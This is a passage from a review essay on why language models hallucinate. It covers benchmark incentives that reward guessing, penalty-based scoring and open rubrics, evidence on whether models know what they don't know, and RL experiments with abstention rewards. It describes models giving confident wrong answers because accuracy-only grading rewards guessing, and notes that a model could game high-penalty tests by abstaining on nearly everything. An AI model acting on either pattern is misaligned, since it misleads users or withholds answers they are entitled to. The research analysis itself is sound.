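On the plain questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, and it also gives wrong answers to 56 percentage points more of the questions. An accuracy leaderboard would put it first. If each wrong answer costs $L$ points, GPT-5-mini comes out ahead when

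$$16.0-20.8L \;>\; 20.6-76.8L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad L \;>\; \frac{4.6}{56.0}\approx 0.08.$$

A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per error is therefore enough to reverse the ranking. With a full point off for each error, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2, where a perfect score is 100.

In the lower half of the table, with the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini is the more accurate of the two, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from its caution. The instruction raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming that its accuracy on the questions it had already been answering didn't change.

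### Penalties, thresholds and open rubrics

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues favour begins with an old idea, a penalty for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is $p-(1-p)L$. This is positive exactly when

$$p \;>\; t=\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise that threshold to 75% and 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so guessing is always worthwhile.

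A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the version with penalties, so both versions rank models identically. Kalai and colleagues use the abstention reward in their main experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

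People have long used such rules in exams. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The instructions in these exams explain how errors are scored, but researchers who penalize language models for errors have usually applied the penalty without stating it in the question. It is then unclear whether the model should answer at 40% confidence or only at 95%, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty.

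An open rubric removes that ambiguity by putting the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain more when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues want testers to add open rubrics to the major benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because they doubt that more hallucination tests would make much difference. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". One extra test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks. Abstaining does lower those scores, so the incentive to abstain on a hallucination test competes with the incentive to guess on all the others.

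An open rubric gives the model a reason to abstain and a threshold for doing so, but the model still has to estimate its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states this limitation for an equivalent scoring rule. With the threshold at 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, but the rule doesn't ensure that the model's estimate is accurate.

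### A consistency check on four models

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They deliberately chose a simple method, in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

In February 2026 they ran this check on all the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives average scores per question.

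| | Plain question, no penalty (accuracy) | Plain question, penalty of 1 | Open rubric, no penalty (accuracy) | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
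| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

On plain questions, the check lowers every model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points. It also cuts the error rate (accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1) from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who followed accuracy alone would still reject the check. With open rubrics, the check raises every score in the table, and it also raises every score at penalties of 3 and 9.

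The gain of one or two points in the open-rubric accuracy column comes from giving the model a second attempt. Abstaining can't improve the score when errors carry no penalty, so for that column Kalai and colleagues instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The result shows that a system can follow whichever rule the question states, without losing accuracy when that rule scores only accuracy. It doesn't give developers who still look only at the accuracy column a reason to reduce errors.

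The check also requires at least three calls to the model where a plain answer needs one, and the experiment didn't adjust for the extra calls. More importantly, Kalai and colleagues changed how they scored existing models but didn't retrain any. The experiment therefore shows which choices open rubrics would reward, but not whether developers would make those choices.

Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, with the rule stated but no check, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of a model's definite answers were right, although the prompt had asked it to answer only if its chance of being right was above 75%.

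So the models respond to incentives, but too little. The experiment is compatible with two explanations. Years of accuracy-only grading may have made the models too willing to answer, or they may be unable to judge their chances of being right well enough to follow the rule.

### From the leaderboard to the model

The premise that developers select and train models by these scores has the least evidence behind it. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI and may have seen this happen, but they don't describe a case in which a company turned down a more reliable model because it scored lower on accuracy. Nor do they measure how hallucination changes when a developer gives a leaderboard more weight. They note that companies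 report many of the ten benchmarks when they release models, which shows that companies care about the scores but doesn't show how the scores affect training.

Their own figures suggest that developers have some freedom over how often their models guess. The scores on plain questions imply that Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of SimpleQA and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third, though the companies behind them face much the same leaderboards. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test. Such large differences in abstention would be hard to explain if accuracy scores determined how willing a model is to guess. They fit better with the weaker claim that leaderboards encourage guessing and some developers resist, which still makes hallucination partly a matter of choice.

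The pressure to guess may also come from sources other than leaderboards. If the people or models that compare responses during post-training rate confident answers higher, a model will learn to sound confident even if every public benchmark penalizes errors. Users may also prefer confident answers, and a company that loses customers to a competitor whose model sounds more confident has a commercial reason to let its own model keep guessing.

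Direct evidence on this is thin. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four families of small open models. Between supervised training and preference training, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four families, by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. This would be expected if raters reward confidence, but the increase was also consistent with a general sharpening of the models' probabilities, and a single rescaling removed most of the difference in calibration. The models' scores under a stated penalty improved over the same two stages, so preference training also made them, in one sense, somewhat better at choosing when to answer.

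The most direct way to test this premise is to change only the reward used in training. Researchers have begun to run such experiments, which can show whether rewarding guessing leads to guessing, regardless of what role leaderboards play.

### Stated penalties and silent users

Open rubrics will only improve benchmarks if models can act on the stated scoring rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. The models were usually wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, so a 100-point penalty made abstaining the best policy for almost every question, but they still answered nearly all of them. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

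Wang and colleagues also had each model state its confidence, then used a separate rule to decide from that confidence whether the model should answer. This raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.69 to just below zero and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. But no model did as well as a program that always abstains, which would score zero.

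Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the wording of the prompt can affect abstention far more than the size of the penalty. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that asked for either an answer or the words "I abstain" raised that average to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, whereas a model that follows the rule would never answer more questions at a higher threshold.

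With the added line, abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to increase. Moon therefore also ran a test in which the models did not have to judge their own confidence. The prompt gave a candidate answer and the probability that it was right, and the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. Its choice still hardly depended on the threshold, so at least part of the problem for these small models is applying the rule. The four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better, generally abstaining more as the threshold rose.

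The incentive argument would predict roughly this poor compliance, since models trained on tests without stated penalties have had little practice in responding to them. Because compliance is poor, a benchmark with open rubrics should compare a model's decisions at several thresholds. Otherwise, a developer could get a respectable score at a high penalty just by making the model abstain on nearly everything.

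People who ask a chatbot about a medicine don't usually state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated penalty are therefore more realistic, and that choosing a suitable level of caution from context is a skill worth testing in itself. A model could do well at every stated threshold and still guess whenever the prompt doesn't mention one. Open rubrics make it possible to reward models for adjusting how often they abstain to suit the stated penalty, but developers would still have to decide how cautious a model should be by default.

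### The structural rebuttal

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. In its strongest form, their argument is that a reward can teach a model to abstain at the right times only if something inside the model differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. They hold that a transformer contains no such signal. It learns which words tend to occur together, and a weak association may belong to a rare truth or to a falsehood. On their account, if training rewards "I don't know", the model will learn which kinds of prompt usually precede that phrase. When a different kind of prompt requires information the model never learned, it will answer with whatever fits the pattern.

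This argument has some merit, since a reward can't give a model facts it lacks. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, new grading rules would change how often models abstain but wouldn't make them better at choosing which questions to decline. Hallucinations would then fall only in proportion to the total number of answers.

The SimpleQA figures count against this. On plain questions, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the time, and about 43% of those answers were right. When told to guess, it answered nearly everything, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right. If its abstentions had been unrelated to what it knew, the two accuracy rates would have been similar. The model has some usable signal of what it knows, but not a very good one, since more than half of the answers it volunteered were wrong.

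The argument also overstates what abstention requires. A model can abstain sensibly without separating rare truths from falsehoods if it declines whenever an association is weak and accepts the loss of some correct answers. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues add that it can be easy for a weak model to recognize its limits. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little must judge how confident to be in its answer.

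A transformer can abstain, because "I don't know" is a sequence of words like any other, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov also claim that a transformer has no means of withholding an answer and can only guess, but they concede that abstention can be a learned pattern. The only remaining question is how well that pattern matches the gaps in the model's knowledge. An architecture that both models share can't explain why o4-mini made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini on the same test.

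Their empirical evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), in which they built a checker that stands between a model and the user. It breaks each answer into simple claims, such as that one river flows into another, and looks them up in a database of about 118,000 facts about American rivers. If the database doesn't support a claim, or the claim breaks a logical rule, the system abstains. It answered 89.1% of questions correctly and gave no false answers to questions outside the database. Ordinary retrieval, without the checker, reached 89.5% accuracy but had no way to abstain.

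The absence of false answers largely follows from the design, because the checker blocks whatever the database doesn't contain and the same database defines what counts as supported. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that a language model wrote about 15% of the database's attributes, that their evaluation assumes the system extracts every claim perfectly, and that they ran each condition only once. Such a checker could still be very useful where a reliable database exists. Its success shows that outside verification can prevent errors, but the rebuttal depends on the stronger claim that nothing else can.

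For that, they rely on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, which they fine-tuned to abstain by replacing wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". Only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, which they describe as barely better than chance. It isn't clear that chance is 50% here, since the share of appropriate abstentions from a model that abstains at random would match the share of test questions that call for abstention. Their definition is also odd for this purpose, because it counts an abstention as appropriate if the database doesn't support the claim, regardless of whether the model had learned the answer. If the database lists a river's length, for example, answering "I don't know" isn't counted as appropriate even when the model never learned the length.

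Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiment is weak evidence about incentives because no condition changed a reward or a scoring rule. They tested imitation of example answers in one small model, and concluded that hallucination persists even when incentives encourage abstention. The training may also have gone badly, since accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.6%, and fell just as far in a version they trained only to recall facts.

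### Limits and incentives together

Many researchers accept parts of both accounts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists four sources of hallucination: limits from computability and statistics, gaps and errors in the training data, evaluations that reward confidently making things up, and a tradeoff between creativity and accuracy. It concludes that hallucination is intrinsic to language models, although people can change how evaluations are scored.

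When a system has to answer every question, the limits set a minimum hallucination rate and incentives raise the rate above it. For example, if GPT-5-mini can get at most about 22% of SimpleQA right, it must get at least about 78% wrong. If the system can abstain, the minimum depends on how many correct answers it still has to give.

GPT-5-mini's results give three points on this tradeoff: 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, or abstaining on everything. The model's limits, including how well it recognizes its own errors, determine which combinations are available, and incentives influence which one a developer picks. Going from 16.0% to 21.8% right adds nearly ten errors for each additional right answer, but it still raises the model's score under accuracy-only grading.

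The remaining 20.8% is harder to assign. A stricter penalty would remove some of those errors, but also some of the 16.0% that are correct. How many correct answers would be lost depends on how well the model can distinguish them from errors.

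## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

A penalty for wrong answers reduces errors efficiently only if some signal indicates which questions the model would get wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and a penalty makes it abstain on 40. If those 40 are random, it loses about 24 right answers and avoids about 16 wrong ones, so about 60% of its remaining answers are right, the same share as before. If it abstains on exactly the 40 it would get wrong, it keeps all 60 right answers and makes no errors.

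Researchers often measure the quality of such a signal by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen question the model gets right than for a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

There are four main candidates for the signal:

- **Token probabilities:** the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer.
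- **Stated confidence:** a percentage that the model writes, or its reply when someone asks whether it can answer.
- **Agreement:** how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question.
- **Internal activations:** the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. A small separate program, called a probe, can learn to predict from them whether an answer will be right.

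### GPT-5-mini's extra guesses

The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues are one piece of evidence that a model can tell when it doesn't know. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got only about 9% of its extra guesses right (5.8 percentage points out of 61.7), so it had mostly abstained where it didn't know the answer.

The same results give a rough measure of the signal. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right. If these include the 16.0% it got right when not told to guess, then without the instruction it answered 73% of the questions it could get right (16.0 of 21.8 percentage points) and 27% of the rest (20.8 of 78.2). A yes-or-no signal with these rates has an AUROC of about 0.73, well above chance (0.5) but far from perfect (1).

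The assumption is a simplification, because answers vary between runs and the instruction may have affected more than the model's willingness to guess. It is also unclear from the figures where the signal comes from. GPT-5-mini may only have learned that questions about minor officials tend to be hard, but even that would help it decide when to abstain.

### Calibration before and after post-training

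Research on this question began with token probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated if the question presented the answer options in the right format. The researchers could also fine-tune models to predict whether the models knew an answer. In 2023, OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 showed that reinforcement learning had worsened its calibration.

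A model's confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is a single letter. On an open question, the model may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues therefore asked each question many times, had another model reduce every reply to a short answer, and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025). They tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four data sets. Base models were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, meaning that an answer given in 70% of replies was right about 70% of the time.

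Their explanation resembles the argument that pretraining makes $\delta$ small, since pretraining should correct any overconfidence that is easy to correct. But the model can only make this correction if it can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. When base models reasoned step by step, their answers depended on reasoning they hadn't yet done, and they were no longer well calibrated. Calibration was also unreliable in the post-trained models, whatever the style of reply.

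A model can become less well calibrated and still assign higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose post-training turns every 60% confidence into 90% and every 30% into 70%. The model is badly overconfident, but the order of its answers hasn't changed, so the AUROC is the same and a developer can correct the problem by raising the cutoff for answering. In the small open models that Moon studied, a single rescaling removed most of the difference in calibration. The GPT-4 result is a good reason not to take a chatbot's probabilities at face value, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot can't learn to abstain.

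Calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, it can be zero for a model that is always wrong, and 100% for a model that is always right but reports 0% confidence. Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration errors alongside accuracy, and these were above 70% for most models when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it. Those models were clearly overconfident, but the figure doesn't show how many errors they could have avoided by abstaining.

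### Asking the model

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, used a model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. The model lists the pieces of information a question requires, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a cutoff. Şenol tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. With a cutoff of 0.9, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

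But right answers also fell, from 86.9% of questions to about 79%, so the models gave up roughly two right answers for each error they avoided. Abstaining at random would have lost more than six right answers per error avoided. Under the scoring rule with penalties, the method is worthwhile only when the penalty for an error is more than about two points. The signal was also coarse. Lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5 raised coverage by less than one percentage point, which suggests that few average confidences fell between those values.

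A model's judgment of its own knowledge can also go out of date. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven open models whether they could answer each of a set of factual questions, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The AUROC ranged from 0.52 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.82 for one with 32 billion. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on new facts, accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC fell in six. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance.

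After the models had learned the new facts, training them to judge their own answers raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven and kept most of the gain in accuracy. This training can therefore fix the problem, at least at this scale, but developers may have to repeat it whenever they add knowledge.

Pretraining alone probably doesn't teach a model to express uncertainty when it lacks knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports on eight small language models in Classical Chinese, English and Japanese. Six internally encoded a difference between real and fabricated history, but their expressions of uncertainty followed the conventions of the training text. The Classical Chinese models hedged more on familiar topics than on unfamiliar ones, because Classical Chinese texts often use phrases of doubt rhetorically. This fits the earlier point that copying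 how often people write "I don't know" makes a model abstain at the wrong times.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

A model's activations can reveal more than its words do. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components, and found some components that indicate whether a model recognizes an entity such as an athlete or a film. Manipulating these components could make a model refuse to answer questions about entities it did recognize, so they influence its behaviour and don't merely correlate with it.

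Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" components is active by default and pushes the model to decline. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, components for familiar entities become active and suppress the refusal, so the model answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" components, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

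The mechanism also fails when no one interferes with it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" components, even though the model had no suitable title to give. When the researchers suppressed those components strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

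This circuit supports the incentive account, since it shows that post-training can make a signal of ignorance trigger abstention. But the signal reflects whether the model recognizes the name more than whether it knows the requested fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that the mechanism for recognizing an entity appears to be separate from those that retrieve information about it. A model may therefore abstain reliably when asked about people it doesn't recognize and still invent birthdays for people it has often read about. The evidence is also limited to one fairly old model and a few prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short, simple prompts.

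### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that decide between answering and abstaining. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score $z_t(x)$ for every possible token $t$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the tokens that typically begin an abstention and $\mathcal{C}$ all the others. The margin

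$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

is positive when the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The test used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Some questions had no definite answer, while others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

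To find the responsible parts, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block, the main components of a transformer. They trained the gates to increase the margin on answerable questions and reduce it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the gates open in one run and closed in another. The components that mattered were those whose gates did not move with the push, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

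Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times lowered the rate at which models answered unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate at which they declined answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins. It declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions.

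So the networks contained information about answerability that their outputs didn't fully reflect. Wang and colleagues similarly found that an outside rule made better use of models' stated confidence than the models did. Better training could in principle close this gap, because the information is already there. However, the only hallucinations Nguyen and colleagues studied were answers to unanswerable questions. They didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up all the errors on SimpleQA.

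### Errors that look like knowledge

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works best when the model has no settled answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so asking it twice would have exposed the guess. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time. In the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on plain SimpleQA questions, about a third of the errors remained for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on many questions, so perhaps fewer of its remaining errors were answers that would change when it was asked again.

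Rewording a question catches some errors that repeating it misses. Kim and colleagues distinguish errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from those that recur whatever the wording, and call the recurring kind "confabulation". *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the word for only the hallucinations that can be detected by semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement between answers.

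Models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence even though they can produce the right answer in other circumstances. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that in 10% to 40% of errors where the model had the relevant knowledge, its certainty exceeded the best cutoff for separating right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, across several models and measures of certainty. These percentages apply only to errors of this kind, not to hallucinations in general.

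*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a strong learned association between Obama and the city rather than guessing blindly. The model uses that association in much the same way as it would recall a true fact.

In one study, researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts each, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the answer begins. They called an error "associated" if the blocking changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

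| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama's errors | 84% | 16% |
| AUROC of detectors on Llama | 0.86–0.93 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Refusal rate after training to refuse them | 82% | 33% |

The detectors mostly measured whether the model was recalling something, not whether what it recalled was true. The refusal result matters more for the incentive account. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse one kind of error at a time while keeping their correct answers. The models learned to refuse most of the unassociated errors but had trouble telling associated errors from facts.

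Larger models can also go wrong when they have all the facts they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. In a simplified example, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity. A model that follows the association between Einstein and relativity will miss the "not" and choose Einstein.

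GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 got between 2.5% and 37.2% of these questions wrong, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about each of the two decisive facts separately. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model answered both of these separate questions correctly. In those cases, checking only whether the model could recall the facts would have given it no reason to abstain.

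Hu and colleagues suggest that associations common in the training data override the decisive fact, though they couldn't inspect that data. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because models made fewer of them when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, detectors based on agreement or related uncertainty measures had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.58, and those based on activations had 0.57 to 0.66. A checker that could read both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99.

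The models had the knowledge to answer correctly, so abstaining isn't the best remedy for these errors. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and slightly hurt Gemini. When the prompt included the profiles, no model got more than 3.4% wrong. The questions were deliberately misleading, so the percentages don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

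### Long answers and unfamiliar subjects

Most of this evidence comes from short answers. A biography of several paragraphs may mix correct claims with invented ones, so a single confidence score for the whole text is of little use. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with other versions of the text, but it misses errors that recur in all of them. Another reason for caution is that Nakkiran and colleagues found base models poorly calibrated in step-by-step reasoning when the models couldn't predict their answers in advance. This is only indirect evidence about long factual texts, which the researchers didn't test.

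Signals can also weaken when the subject changes. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier improved decisions by 12.2 percentage points on the benchmarks it was trained for, but by 6.9 points on two others. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes "unknown unknowns", where nothing in a model's internal state reflects its ignorance. It says these often involve novel concepts or data unlike the training data. Rewarding abstention can't help then unless training first creates a signal.

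### How many errors incentives could reach

Cheang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. If training could make Llama-3-8B refuse 82% of its unassociated errors and 33% of its associated ones, it would remove

$$0.84\times 82\% + 0.16\times 33\% \approx 74\%$$

of all its errors on these prompts. The share is probably lower for the subjects people ask about most. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 34% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones, which brings the estimate down to about 68%.

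Both figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. They combine results from separate training runs on small models, and they don't account for any correct answers the model would stop giving. The line between associated errors and other errors is also somewhat arbitrary. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so some errors that resemble recall may have been put in the other group. If larger models make fewer blind guesses because they have learned more facts, associated errors may also make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

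Better incentives could plausibly remove most errors that occur when the model has learned little about the subject, lacks necessary information or gives unstable answers. The singleton argument predicts these same errors. False associations are much harder to remove. A severe enough penalty would suppress them too, but the model would also withhold many true answers that it cannot distinguish from them. Removing false associations while withholding fewer true answers would require better training data, more careful reasoning or a check against an outside source.

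## What happens when training penalises wrong answers

If models guess because training rewards guessing, changing the rewards should change how often they guess. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing the results. Almost all of these experiments used small open models and short answers that a program can check.

### Eight answers to one question

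Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, a checker scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and responses below it less likely.

Suppose a model gives one right answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of response is from the group average under three reward rules.

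| Reward for right / wrong / abstaining | Group average | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 (binary) | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 / 0 / 0.3 | 0.2375 | +0.76 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | −0.375 | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |

Under binary reward, an abstention and an error both score 0.125 below the group average. The five definite answers average 0.2, which is above the group average, so training favours answering even though four of the five were wrong. With 0.3 credit for abstaining, an abstention scores 0.06 above the average and an error 0.24 below. Answering now has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right exceeds 30%, and it was right in only 20% of its attempts.

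With a one-point penalty for errors, an abstention scores above the average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes this rule for setting the threshold at 50% on every question, however hard. It proposes a reward of $1-2\hat{p}$ for abstaining, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that are right. This strengthens both the push to abstain and the push to answer, but the threshold stays at 50%, because $1-2\hat{p}$ exceeds the expected score for answering, $2\hat{p}-1$, exactly when $\hat{p}$ is below one half.

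If all eight responses to a question get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore can't reinforce abstaining in a model that never abstains, or correct answers in a model that always does.

### Two copies of one model

The cleanest comparison comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. One copy of each model got a binary reward, and another got +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets.

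| | Before training: right / wrong | Binary reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

Binary reward almost eliminated abstention, and the error rate rose in three of the four rows. It fell for Llama with retrieval because the model gave many more right answers. Compared with binary reward, the three-way reward cut errors by 61% to 82% but also lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points.

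Abstentions were also more common on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. Without retrieval, about 37% of Llama's definite answers were right after binary training, compared with about 60% after three-way training. Random abstention would have left that share unchanged. Since the model, the data and the algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that rewarding guesses makes models guess, at least at this size, though it doesn't show how much weight companies give to such rewards.

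### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to abstention

Other studies measured how much standard training reduced abstention. *KARL* (2026) reports that binary reward on factual questions raised accuracy but eliminated abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them questions with no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary number. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one of three test sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the refusal rate was above 9% for only one combination of model and test set.

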